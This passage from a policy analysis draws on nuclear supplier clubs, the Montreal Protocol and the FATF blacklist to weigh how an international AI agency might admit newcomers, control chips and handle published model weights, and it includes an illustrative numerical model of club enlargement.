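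Verdier tested this with data on when up to 157 countries ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which most states renounce nuclear weapons. At any given time, a country in a lasting rivalry was 41% less likely to ratify than one without. A superpower's guarantee of defence raised the rate of ratification by 71%, except in Latin America. Richer countries, which could more easily afford a bomb, were slower to join. The affordability test is the weakest, because wealth may reflect other things, such as a civilian nuclear industry that inspections would inconvenience. The number of states that had already ratified made no noticeable difference. This is some evidence that legitimacy pressure, in which outsiders are shamed into joining as membership grows, was weak in this case.

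Ratification also slowed to about half its usual rate between 1977 and 1991, when the states that supplied nuclear technology had fallen out and could no longer deny it to outsiders. Verdier conjectures that costlier sanctions lead to more exclusion, but his mathematical model implies that a founder who finds sanctions expensive should pay more states to join, so that fewer are left to punish. The conjecture fits the model only if the founder fails to raise its payments when its sanctions weaken, and Verdier reports that the superpowers did fail to raise theirs. An AI agency whose chip controls stopped working would also have to choose between paying more and losing applicants.

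Verdier treats the nuclear powers as a single actor, whereas Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the superpowers' dealings with each other made the nonproliferation regime possible. Each superpower feared that it would restrain its own allies while the other let its allies arm. By colluding, they could guard against this and share the burden of enforcement. They had the means to coerce only a few states, so most had to comply voluntarily under a "grand bargain". Coe and Vaynman found support for the theory in how the superpowers negotiated the NPT and in data on how they reacted to states that failed to join or comply.

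Voluntary compliance depends in turn on enforcement. Hal Brands, reviewing the article in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), stresses that states held back because they expected the great powers to restrain their rivals too. When only a few outsiders refuse, the great powers can put pressure on all of them, and other states have a reason to comply. When many refuse, the great powers cannot put enough pressure on each, and some complying states will reconsider. A growing number of capable outsiders could therefore cause a sudden loss of control even if none of them mattered much individually.

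In the model, the founders also have a reason to treat a newcomer differently if it is strong enough to protect other states from pressure. The original two can no longer collude effectively without such a state, so they would need it among the enforcers, whatever they decided about smaller states. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes a similar problem in the nuclear regime, where rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation that supported it.

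Historians disagree about why the superpowers colluded. Coe and Vaynman trace it to France's conduct in NATO and China's split with the Soviet Union, from which each superpower learned that allies with nuclear weapons were less obedient. Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in the forum, gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the superpowers' growing equality and mutual vulnerability. If Nuti is right, American and Chinese leaders would probably need to feel about equally exposed before they enforced AI limits together, and a large American lead in chips could make such cooperation less likely.

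### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and not an estimate. Control of some AI capability is worth 100 to the members if it holds and nothing if it fails. There are *k* capable outsiders, and each independently breaks control with probability 0.1, for example by publishing a model's weights. Control survives all of them with probability 0.9^*k*, so its expected value is 100 × 0.9^*k*. Admitting one outsider removes the risk from that state and costs 5 in concessions. Before paying, the members gain

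100 × 0.9^(*k* − 1) − 100 × 0.9^*k* = 10 × 0.9^(*k* − 1).

If there is only one outsider, members gain 10 by admitting it and give up 5. If there are seven, admitting one gains them 5.3, still slightly more than they give up. If there are eight, the gain falls to 4.8, and members who judge each application separately will refuse, because control would probably fail anyway with seven outsiders remaining.

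Admitting all *k* outsiders at once brings a gain of 100 × (1 − 0.9^*k*) at a cost of 5*k*. The gain exceeds the cost for up to sixteen outsiders. At sixteen the gain is 81.5 and the cost is 80, while at seventeen the gain is 83.3 and the cost is 85. With seventeen or more, the members do better to admit nobody than to use either approach.

When there are between eight and sixteen outsiders, the members could gain a good deal by enlarging the club but may never begin. With ten outsiders, the members lose about 2 in total from the first three admissions but gain enough from the next seven to end up 15 ahead. They would accept the early losses if they could commit to a timetable, but if they have to vote on each applicant, the first vote will probably fail.

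The timing of the outsiders' arrival also matters a lot. If they become capable one at a time, and members admit each before the next arrives, there is never more than one outsider and every admission gains 10. The club stalls only if a backlog builds up, either because its members wait or because many states become capable together. Outsiders that had to train their own systems would probably reach the threshold one after another, so a quick agency could keep up. But if a developer published the weights of a model that crossed the threshold, a backlog would form within days. Even with prompt admission, by the seventeenth newcomer the members would have given away 85 in concessions to avoid an expected loss of 83.

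Newcomers may also ask for more once they know how much damage they could do. If the amount each asks for rises from 5 to 8, admitting them one at a time benefits the club only when there are at most three outsiders, and admitting them all at once only when there are at most five. As the capability gets cheaper, more states acquire it, and each may ask for more because it has a better alternative to joining.

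### Harm that adds up

The club stalls in this example because one leak is enough to destroy everything. Many harms don't work like that. Suppose each outsider does the members 10 units of harm regardless of what the others do, perhaps by taking business from companies that obey the limits. Admitting any outsider then prevents 10 units of harm at a price of 5, however many outsiders there are. The members can therefore admit outsiders one at a time, in any order, without a plan. They would continue at a price of 8 too, and would stop only if it rose above 10.

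The two cases are closer than they look when each outsider is unlikely to break control. If the probability is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the first admission gains 1. If each admission means giving up 0.5, again half the first gain, admitting outsiders one at a time is worthwhile with up to 69 outsiders instead of seven. The club still stalls beyond that number, but few technologies have had that many capable outsiders.

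An AI agency would face both sorts of harm. One state that lets its developers publish a dangerous model's weights undoes the restraint of all the others. Chip exports could have a similar effect if any single supplier could serve every buyer the members had refused. Lost sales and ordinary crime committed with models from non-member states should be roughly proportional to the outsiders' activity. Founders worried mainly about published weights would have to admit every likely publisher early or not rely on membership at all, while those worried about unfair competition could admit members gradually.

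### Other assumptions about newcomers

We can vary the first example in two ways. Newcomers might weaken the rules, as with the five states voting on strictness, so that each admission reduces the value of control by 2%. Or the members might be able to coerce an outsider into compliance and lose 3 by doing so, which is less than they would lose by making concessions.

| Assumption | Most outsiders for which dealing with one pays | Most outsiders for which dealing with all at once pays |
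|---|---|---|
| Concessions cost 5 each | 7 | 16 |
| Concessions cost 8 each | 3 | 5 |
| Concessions cost 5 and each newcomer weakens control by 2% | 5 | 8 |
| Coercion costs 3 each | 12 | 32 |

A small loss of strictness weakens the case for a large enlargement surprisingly much, because the losses build up with each newcomer. A low price of coercion strengthens the case, but the price of 3 is unlikely to last. It would rise as outsiders began trading with each other or making their own chips, and Verdier's result suggests that the coerced states would need closer inspection.

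If newcomers gain a veto over later admissions, they can demand payment for their consent. Suppose each existing newcomer demands 1 whenever the club admits another. Even if outsiders arrive one at a time, so that each admission brings a gain of 10, the total payment rises from 5 for the first to 10 for the sixth, and the seventh would require 11, more than the gain. Founders could avoid this by deciding admissions by majority vote or by fixing the entry conditions in advance.

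Outsiders might also apply together. Ten applying as a bloc are worth 65 to the members, or 6.5 each, whereas one applying alone is worth only 3.9. States that the club has turned away individually therefore have a good reason to combine, and as a bloc they can ask for more than 5 each. The partnership of mid-sized economies that the Uppsala memo proposes could gain bargaining power this way even before it had trained a competitive model.

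The members are worse off if the outsiders are likely to break control together. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that all ten do so at once, perhaps in response to the same crisis, and that otherwise none does. Admitting nine of them would then achieve nothing, because the tenth would still break control in the same circumstances. By admitting all ten, the members would gain 10 and lose 50. They would do better to prevent the crisis or prepare for the capability to spread.

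### What the models take as given

We have no basis for choosing 0.1 over 0.01 as the chance that a capable state would let a dangerous model out, yet using 0.01 instead of 0.1 moves the point at which single admissions stop being worthwhile from seven to 69. We also do not know how much the existing members would lose by granting a seat. Verdier could check his model against independent records of rivalry, alliances and wealth, but no comparable data exist for AI.

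Verdier also assumes that everyone knows every state's compliance costs. But governments that want better terms have a reason to exaggerate their costs, and officials may not know how close their own companies are to a dangerous capability. Most of the models treat the founders as a single actor, but a real application could divide them. Washington might welcome an ally that Beijing saw as a second American vote, and the application could fail even though admitting the ally would make both safer.

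The models also largely leave out time. In the worked example, an outsider becomes a member as soon as admission is worthwhile, but accession actually takes negotiation, ratification and preparation for inspections. If that took two years and new states became capable every six months, four would be waiting by the time the first was admitted. At a price of 8, four is too many for admitting one state at a time to be worthwhile.

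## What supplier clubs did as nuclear, missile and dual-use technology spread

Clubs of exporting states have often taken far longer than two years to admit a new supplier, and some suppliers never got in. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1975, covers nuclear materials and equipment. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which seven industrial states founded in 1987, covers missiles, drones and rockets that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement, dating from 1995, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. None of the three is based on a treaty. Members agree on a list of sensitive goods and on conditions for selling them, and each government decides on its own exports.

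All three clubs act by consensus, so any member can block the addition of an item to the list or the admission of a new member. As more states in each field learned to make the listed goods, members had to choose between admitting those states and leaving them free to sell. Those choices are the closest we have to a test of supplier co-optation.

### Why new suppliers weaken control

Most states that built nuclear weapons bought part of what they needed. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, therefore argues that competition among sellers largely determines how far nuclear weapons spread. The crucial purchases are enrichment and reprocessing plants, which produce the explosive material. A buyer with several possible suppliers can demand lower prices, better equipment and looser conditions. More suppliers also give it more ways to set them against each other.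 There are 5 ways to choose four bidders from five suppliers, and 210 ways to choose four from ten.

India skilfully played suppliers against each other in the 1950s. Its officials let the British know enough about a French reactor offer to worry them, and Britain then supplied a better design on easier terms. When the head of the Indian programme accepted an invitation to Moscow in 1955, American officials expected a Soviet offer and worked harder to win the business. India refused international inspection of what it bought. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device, using plutonium it had made with a Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology.

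Great powers can stop this bidding if they organise the sellers into a cartel. In Gheorghe's account, cartel members refuse, with rare exceptions, to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants, and they sell reactors only to buyers that accept inspections. Whether the great powers can run a cartel depends on how many of them there are and how intense their rivalry is. She expects very strong control with one great power, strong control with two whose rivalry is mild, weak control with two whose rivalry is intense, and almost none with several intense rivals.

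To test this, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Between 1945 and 1974, when the superpowers could not cooperate on a cartel, seven states acquired nuclear weapons. Two more acquired them between 1975 and 1990, after the Nuclear Suppliers Group had formed. From 1991 to 2014, with the United States dominant, North Korea acquired nuclear weapons and South Africa gave up its own. Her later book, *Market of Doom*, uses the same periods and contrasts China, India and Israel, which exploited the early competition, with Brazil and Iraq, which came too late to do so.

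South Korea's decision to abandon its purchase of a reprocessing plant, under American pressure, shows how the cartel worked. In the mid-1970s Seoul wanted to buy the plant from France and reactors from Canada. The United States first proposed a reprocessing centre shared by several countries, then realised that this gave Seoul another offer to bargain with. So it went to the suppliers as well. France agreed to withdraw if someone compensated it, and Canada said it would withhold its reactors unless Seoul dropped the French plant. Early in 1976 Seoul began to back down. The United States could deal with France and Canada separately because they were the only other suppliers it had to persuade.

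Early (2020), reviewing the article, thinks simpler explanations fit the same trends. Treaties and norms against nuclear weapons grew stronger over these decades, whatever the balance of power. Suppliers may also have learned from India's test which technologies were unsafe to share, in which case they would not start sharing them again even if the cartel broke down. He adds that nobody can yet test the article's prediction for a world of several great powers. Three periods are too few to separate these explanations, especially since the NPT came into force, India tested its device and the suppliers organised themselves all within about six years.

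Two other points complicate Gheorghe's account. The Nuclear Suppliers Group records that it did not meet regularly between 1978 and 1991, so for most of the second period the cartel consisted of written guidelines and whatever the superpowers did to enforce them. Gheorghe also quotes the nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs, who writes that East-West strife never threatened the group's effectiveness. If he is right, the intensity of the rivalry mattered less than she claims. That would be good news for an AI agency, because the United States and China could then police suppliers together while remaining opponents on most other matters.

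### How long new suppliers waited

The table below compares when each state could export with what the club did about it. The nuclear dates come from Gheorghe and show when each state had joined the market, except for India's, which is the year it first produced plutonium. For missiles, *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) reports that South Africa, China and Israel had promised by the early 1990s to follow the regime's export guidelines. Those promises suggest that they had something to export. India's missile date is the year the United States announced support for India's entry into the regime, so the true gap is longer.

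| Supplier and club | Able to export by | Outcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, nuclear | Mid-1970s | Admitted 1978 | About 3 years |
| South Africa, nuclear | Mid-1970s | Admitted 1995 | About 20 years |
| China, nuclear | Mid-1970s | Admitted 2004 | About 29 years |
| India, nuclear | 1964 | Failed to gain entry in 2016 | 52 years by then, 41 of them since the group began |
| Pakistan, nuclear | Mid-1970s | Never admitted; sold enrichment technology | About 50 years so far |
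| South Africa, missile | Early 1990s | Admitted 1995 | About 4 years |
| China, missile | Early 1990s | Applied 2004, still outside in 2022 | About 30 years by then |
| Israel, missile | Early 1990s | Still outside in 2022, but follows the guidelines | About 30 years by then |
| India, missile | 2010 at the latest | Admitted 2016 | At least 6 years |

These gaps include both the time when a supplier did not want to join and the time when members would not admit it. We can't separate the two for China's nuclear exports, but we partly can for its missile exports, because China applied to join in 2004 and was still waiting 18 years later.

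The clubs did not admit the most important suppliers first. The nuclear group admitted Luxembourg twenty years before China, and Malta in the same year as China, though neither Luxembourg nor Malta sells reactors. The clubs have also nearly stopped growing. Only three states have joined the nuclear group since 2005, and none since 2013. The missile regime admitted 27 states between 1990 and 2004, according to the dates in India Strategic's *What is MTCR?*, and has admitted only India since.

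Pakistan was a supplier outside the cartel, and North Korea and Iran both obtained its enrichment technology. This helped North Korea build a bomb and brought Iran within reach of one. Pakistani officials have blamed a rogue network, though experts doubt that the government was uninvolved. Gheorghe regards these sales as a sign of the cartel's strength, because few other buyers dared to deal with an outsider and risk American anger. She may be right that there were few, but those willing to take the risk were among the buyers the cartel most wanted to stop.

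### How one member can keep a newcomer out

A state that wants to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) applies through the French foreign ministry, and each member makes its own assessment. The MTCR says that members tend to consider whether an applicant would strengthen efforts against proliferation and whether it enforces effective export controls. In practice, Brockmann and colleagues write, members also act on their own political disputes. Russia has refused every applicant from the EU or NATO since Bulgaria joined in 2004, and at least nine EU states have applied in that time. Türkiye blocks Cyprus. The United States and others have opposed China and Kazakhstan, both of which Russia supports, and the United States cites weak export controls. A deal to admit both sides' candidates seems possible in principle, but the members have not made one.

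The nuclear group has the same difficulty with India and Pakistan. The United States and Russia want to admit India, while China prefers Pakistan. The stated reason for refusing each country, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, is that it has not joined the NPT. India's admission to the missile regime suggests that rivalry matters too. India joined that regime in June 2016, about a week after failing to enter the nuclear group at a meeting in Seoul, according to domain-b's *India gains admission to missile control regime, MTCR* (2016). China belongs to the nuclear group but not the missile regime, so it could block India only from the nuclear group.

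Countries are also waiting to join the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia has kept Montenegro out, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*. A member that the European Commission did not name has blocked Albania. At the end of the annual meetings in 2024 and 2025, the chair reported only that members had "reviewed the progress of current membership applications".

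In the formal models, newcomers with a veto could demand concessions in return for consenting to later admissions. The real clubs have fared worse, because some members seem unwilling to consent for anything the others will offer. If two rival states are both becoming capable, the one that enters first can shut the other out for decades. If an AI agency decided by consensus, its founders would have to admit both rivals together or expect the second to be kept out.

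### Trade with India, without a seat

The Nuclear Suppliers Group requires a buyer without recognised nuclear-weapon status to accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear facilities. India, which had a weapons programme outside the NPT, could not meet that condition. The group exempted it in 2008 after the United States, which had negotiated a civil nuclear agreement with India, pressed the other members to agree. India promised to open its civilian reactors to inspectors and to continue its pause in nuclear testing. China, a member since 2004, did not block the exemption but has since opposed Indian membership.

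The difference is probably that an exemption lets a state trade without giving it the power that comes with a seat. Suppliers gained a large customer and India could buy fuel, but India got no vote on the rules and no veto over Pakistan's admission. The exemption also used up much of the group's bargaining power, because access to nuclear trade was the main thing it could have offered India in return for stricter commitments.

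Pakistan saw the matter differently. Ahmed and Khan, in *Eroding Multilateral Architecture and Nuclear Non-proliferation Regime*, complain that the group did not require India to accept inspection of all its facilities, ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests or stop producing material for bombs. They add that the group exists because India misused nuclear imports. They think members decide on admissions and sales by "geopolitical alignment", and they want the same criteria for every applicant. Both are Pakistani diplomats, so they have an interest in the outcome. But the complaint is old and not only Pakistan's. T. V. Paul, a political scientist, called the group a "self-selected cartel" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

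The group says its guidelines do not discriminate, since members that import nuclear goods must give the same assurances as everyone else. This addresses complaints about the terms of trade, but the excluded states mainly object to having no say in setting them.

Despite this legitimacy pressure, the clubs have kept their membership restricted and invited outsiders to follow the rules without joining. The nuclear group states that declaring adherence brings "no rights or privileges". Only three states had used the missile regime's formal procedure by 2022, eight years after it began. The current list of adherents includes Cyprus and Kazakhstan, whose applications members had blocked, and Estonia and Latvia, which belong to the EU and would face Russia's veto. So the offer has appealed mostly to states that were already willing to follow the rules.

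An AI agency could offer a similar exemption, for example by guaranteeing a state access to advanced chips if it let inspectors into its largest data centres. This might satisfy a government that mainly wanted the chips, but it would not satisfy one that wanted a say in setting the limits. Each exemption would also give the remaining outsiders another grievance.

### What Russia's seat in Wassenaar cost

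Wassenaar replaced COCOM, a group of 17 mostly Western states that had restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that the governments behind the change wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high-technology markets. Admitting Russia made sense while they hoped it would become a partner, but membership also gave Russia a veto over future controls, including any that might one day apply to it.

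Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used that veto against several proposed additions to the control list. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that a growing number of states responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. The Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and the UK were among the first, according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list*. On 8 September 2025 the European Commission added the blocked items to the EU's common list. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that they include quantum technology, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, and advanced computing circuits. This was the first time since the invasion that the Commission had acted without international consensus, according to the Financial Times, cited in Holland High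 Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*.

American and European officials had also talked about excluding Russia or carrying on without it, an idea that WorldECR (2024) calls "Wassenaar minus one". Russia could presumably have vetoed its own expulsion under the consensus rule, but governments could copy the blocked controls into national law without a Wassenaar vote.

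The club's own members bypassed it this way, and it worked fairly well because the states that copied the controls make much of the equipment. Wassenaar also kept functioning. The University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025) points exporters to a summary of list changes from December 2025, and SIPRI notes that all the export control clubs still managed small updates. The main drawback was delay, as the EU acted more than three and a half years after the invasion. If the computing power needed for a fixed AI capability falls tenfold a year, the rate guessed in the Epoch AI essay, it would fall about 3,000-fold in that time. Meanwhile, states that did not copy the controls could sell the goods legally, and companies had to follow different rules in different countries.

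Members have also loosened a club's rules on their own to sell more. In July 2020 the United States unilaterally decided to treat some large, slower drones as less sensitive than the missile regime's guidelines had. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) says this was partly to increase sales. An AI agency's founders could likewise loosen its rules by reinterpreting a limit that had begun to reduce their companies' sales.

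### Whether membership made suppliers more careful

Most members of these clubs export with some restraint, but many had chosen restraint before they joined, so the clubs would look effective even if membership changed nothing. The missile regime favors applicants that already have working export controls based on its guidelines. Russia and South Africa promised to follow those guidelines several years before they became members in 1995, and South Africa had also given up its nuclear weapons by then. Romania entered the nuclear group in 1990, just after the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator who had tried to keep open the option of building a nuclear bomb.

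France and West Germany are better evidence that membership can change behaviour, because neither wanted to join the nuclear group. Both joined under American and Soviet pressure, and France then gave up its sale to South Korea. Even so, in 1978 a French company sold Romania shielded chambers for extracting plutonium, at a lower price and with less intrusive inspections than an American rival had offered. Romanian scientists extracted plutonium in them in 1985.

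China's record since joining the group in 2004 is mixed. Gheorghe reports that it has supplied nuclear technology to Pakistan, despite the group's rule against such sales to states outside the NPT. We don't know whether China would have sold more, or to more countries, if it had stayed out.

Membership can still help suppliers that already want to be careful. Members of the nuclear group tell each other when they refuse to export a dual-use item, and no other member should approve the same sale without consulting the one that refused. This makes it harder for a buyer to try one seller after another until somebody agrees. The club therefore needs every serious supplier, including those that would have been careful without it. The record supports admitting suppliers that are already fairly willing. It gives much less reason to think that membership will reform an unwilling one, unless the strongest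 members also apply pressure, as they did in the 1970s.

### Where AI resembles these technologies

Chips are the closest match, because governments can license each sale and a new chip-making state would have much the same effect as a new seller of reactors. The machines that make chips are more like enrichment plants, because whoever has them can eventually stop depending on suppliers. Members of an AI supplier club could follow the nuclear group's example by refusing to sell the machines while selling chips to buyers that accept inspections. Gheorghe describes a Russian practice of building, owning and operating a reactor in the buyer's country. A club member could similarly run a data centre abroad, letting the customer use the chips without controlling them.

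The resemblance is weaker when it comes to counting. Gheorghe could trace 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants over 75 years, whereas the world already has computing power equal to millions of advanced chips. Politics would also be a problem, because today's chip controls are aimed largely at China. If China were a founder of the agency and the agency decided on export lists by consensus, China could veto controls on itself, as Russia can in Wassenaar. Washington would probably keep its chip controls outside the agency, as it and its allies already do. The agency would then have limits on training but no common policy on chips, the main input.

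The comparison mostly fails for published weights. Gheorghe's suppliers compete for sales, and a cartel works by persuading them to give up some revenue. A developer that publishes weights charges nothing, so other members have no sale to compete for, and a government has no sale to license unless the law treats publication as an export. Anyone who downloads a model can also copy it and give it away almost for free, which the buyer of a reactor cannot do. Fear of American anger deterred most states from buying Pakistani enrichment technology, but it would be less likely to deter downloads because officials would find it very hard to learn who had downloaded a file.

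Recruiting a developer's home state into a supplier club could still affect unpublished weights, if the state joined and brought its companies under control before the release. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took about three years to admit Italy and about 29 to admit China. By comparison, open-weight developers have recently matched ordinary advances at the frontier in four to seven months.

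## How the ozone and money-laundering regimes used payments and penalties

The supplier clubs kept many capable states waiting for decades, but two regimes founded in the late 1980s brought nearly every state under rules that a few had written. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Newcomers to the Protocol got votes and money, while most states that follow FATF standards have never been members.

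### What the ozone treaty threatened and offered

The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and the cleaning of circuit boards. The original Protocol required member states (parties) to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. But a tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes two ways outsiders could undo the cuts. Companies could move their plants to a non-party and sell the chemicals back, and large developing countries could expand their own use and production. China and India had nearly 40% of the world's people and still used few CFCs. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four, according to Pfluger's *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template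 for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2010).

The negotiators began with trade restrictions. Parties had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993. They also had to ban imports of listed products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and to consider a ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them. UNEP's *Article 4*, the original text of these restrictions, adds that parties should discourage exports of technology for making CFCs. It also exempts imports from any non-party that the parties find to be fully complying with the limits, so a state could avoid the import bans without joining.

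Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals per person each year got ten extra years to comply. Rich countries could exceed their own production limits by up to 15% to supply them, so that developing countries would have less reason to build their own factories. The delay was a large concession. Pfluger reports a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four followed the rules.

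China and India still refused to join and said that richer countries should pay the cost of their compliance. At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties agreed to set up a fund to pay such costs. They gave it $160 million for its first three years and assessed a further $80 million to cover China and India. A committee of seven developing and seven developed countries runs the fund, and a vote passes only with support from both groups. The parties also promised to transfer substitute technology on favourable terms, but not the non-commercial terms that developing countries had wanted.

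UNEP's *Status of ratification/accession/acceptance/approval of the agreements* (2004) lists the dates of the two accessions and South Korea's, which can be compared with the timing of these steps.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1989 | The Protocol takes effect, with the grace period |
| January 1990 | Parties stop importing the main chemicals from non-parties |
| June 1990 | The London meeting agrees on the fund |
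| January 1991 | The fund begins work on an interim basis |
| June 1991 | China joins |
| February 1992 | South Korea joins |
| June 1992 | India joins |
| January 1993 | Parties stop exporting the main chemicals to non-parties |
| May 1993 at the latest | Parties stop importing listed products that contain them |

### Whether threats, payments or substitutes did the work

China stayed out for seventeen months after the import ban began, then joined within a year of the agreement on the fund. India joined a year later. Each country joined both the Protocol and the London Amendment, which contained the new terms, on the same day. This suggests they were accepting the improved offer and would have refused the original one. Pfluger, drawing on earlier studies of the two governments, also concludes that payments mattered most and the threat of trade sanctions second.

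In his account, the two governments had different reasons. China had large exporters that wanted the new technology and access to foreign markets, and its environment agency expected to gain staff and authority from running the projects. In India, two-thirds of the users were small or informal businesses that the government could barely identify. Indian officials also feared having to buy substitutes from foreign companies that might control the price. India joined reluctantly because it saw no better way to get help and avoid sanctions.

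South Korea is the best evidence that the threat of trade restrictions mattered. Its factories supplied 36% of the CFCs it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, so it could probably soon have done without imports, and a ban on selling it CFCs would then have had little effect. Early estimates of the cost of adapting were also far higher than the money it could expect from the fund. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the trade provisions could have done it great damage by blocking sales to the United States and Europe.

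The parties never imposed the widest version of that ban, which would have covered products made with CFCs but not containing them. In 1993 their expert panel found that traces would be very expensive to detect in some of these products and undetectable in others, such as electronics that a factory had cleaned with CFCs, and the parties dropped the idea. South Korea had joined the year before, and the threat of this wider ban may have helped persuade it, even though nobody could have enforced the ban.

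UNEP's list shows that more than twenty developing countries joined before the London meeting, including Egypt, Nigeria, Malaysia and Brazil, although the OECD states that very few did apart from Mexico. At least fifteen of them joined in 1989, the year before the import ban. The trade threat and the grace period may therefore have been enough to persuade many states, though not the two that could do most harm. About fifteen states joined in the eighteen months after London, and about fifty more in 1992 and 1993, after China had joined and as the remaining bans approached. This roughly fits Barrett's model of trade bans, in which each new member leaves outsiders with fewer trading partners. But the fund was also open to most of these states, and the OECD considers it impossible to separate its effect from that of the bans.

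Cheaper substitutes made both the threat and the payment easier to make. In October 1986, nearly a year before the Protocol, the American chemical company DuPont announced that it could sell alternatives to CFCs in volume within five years, given suitable incentives. Many users later found that they could do without CFCs and related chemicals. In 1989 DuPont expected unrelated alternatives to replace 32% of CFC use by 2000, and in 1993 it expected 49%. Texas Instruments saved over $300,000 a year by changing how it made circuit boards. World production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade, according to Dugoua (2021).

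*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) compared the CFC emissions implied by cooperation with those implied by states acting alone, and rejected the view that the treaty only wrote down what states would have done anyway. DuPont's condition also suggests that the treaty changed what happened. The company would have had little reason to build factories for more expensive chemicals if its customers could have gone on buying CFCs, so the expected controls probably brought some of the substitutes to market. Cheap substitutes explain why $240 million could pay for the first three years, but not why China and India waited for the money.

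Countries could join the ozone regime before they had to limit their use of the chemicals it controlled. Between 1986 and 1994, China's consumption of CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals, rose from 46,600 tonnes to 90,900, weighted by damage to ozone, and India's rose from 2,390 to 7,000. The grace period made both increases legal. Some delay was tolerable because total emissions were falling. An AI agency could offer a similar delay if it was worried about harms that accumulate over time, but not if one published model could defeat its purpose.

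Legal production for developing countries also let smugglers disguise new chemicals as recycled ones or divert shipments in transit. The OECD puts illegal trade at about 20,000 tonnes a year. An agency that allowed newcomers to keep buying chips during a transition would have to check that the chips stayed where the buyer said they were.

The Montreal Protocol solved a problem that a threshold agency would face repeatedly, which is how to tighten a limit without needing every state to ratify the change. The parties can use an "adjustment" to speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list, and it binds every party six months later. In theory a majority can adopt an adjustment, though in practice the parties act by consensus. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 1997 the Protocol had 163 parties, but 116 had ratified the London Amendment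 and 72 the later Copenhagen Amendment. States that didn't ratify an amendment counted as non-parties for trade in the chemicals it added. If each reduction in an AI agency's compute threshold required ratification, the agency could have many members but few that accepted its current limit. The founders could avoid this by treating a lower threshold as an adjustment, though newcomers might ask for more in return for accepting such a rule.

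### Governing states without giving them seats

The Financial Action Task Force, by contrast, has only about 40 members, and they write the standards. Most other states have no vote of their own on the standards. They belong to regional bodies whose members assess one another's laws against those standards. Zagaris (2004), in *The Merging of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism*, counts the regional organisations in Europe and the Americas among those that spread the regime around the world.

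In 2000 the task force began publishing a list of "non-cooperative" countries and territories. According to FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories (NCCT) Initiative*, reviewers examined 47 jurisdictions over two years. Each jurisdiction could comment on a draft report and discuss it with the reviewers face to face before the task force adopted the report at its own meeting. The task force listed 15 jurisdictions in 2000 and 8 more in 2001. Under its standards, financial institutions were to pay close attention to dealings with those places.

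Seven of the fifteen listed jurisdictions had passed new laws by October 2000, four months after the first list, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Not so non-co-operative now*. The task force kept all seven on the list because it wanted to see the laws working. In February 2001 it announced that it would decide in June on counter-measures against any of the original fifteen that had made too little progress, and it offered technical help to those that wanted it (FATF 2001). That June it removed the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama after legal reforms and added six other jurisdictions (Zagaris 2001, *FATF Removes 4 and Adds 6 Jurisdictions to the Non-Cooperative List*). The list was empty by October 2006.

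All 23 jurisdictions therefore satisfied the task force within about six years. However, the task force chose which places to list, and some might have reformed anyway. Governments everywhere also focused more on terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001. The laws passed within four months of the list are stronger evidence of its effect, because they followed it closely and came before the attacks. We would still need to know how many similar jurisdictions changed their laws without being listed.

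### Whether banks enforced the list

The usual explanation is that listing frightens investors. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), by the political scientist Julia Morse, argues that banks see a listed country as risky if they trust the task force's judgement. Some then restrict lending and investment there, which gives a government that competes for foreign capital a reason to change its laws. According to International Law Reporter (2022), her later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, describes how large economies work through the task force and enlist global banks to keep illicit money out of the financial system. If private banks penalise a listed country, the task force's members don't have to do so themselves.

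*FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) disputes the market explanation. It describes its results as preliminary but in line with earlier findings that cast doubt on that explanation. If it is right, governments may have responded to official pressure, the threat of counter-measures or embarrassment.

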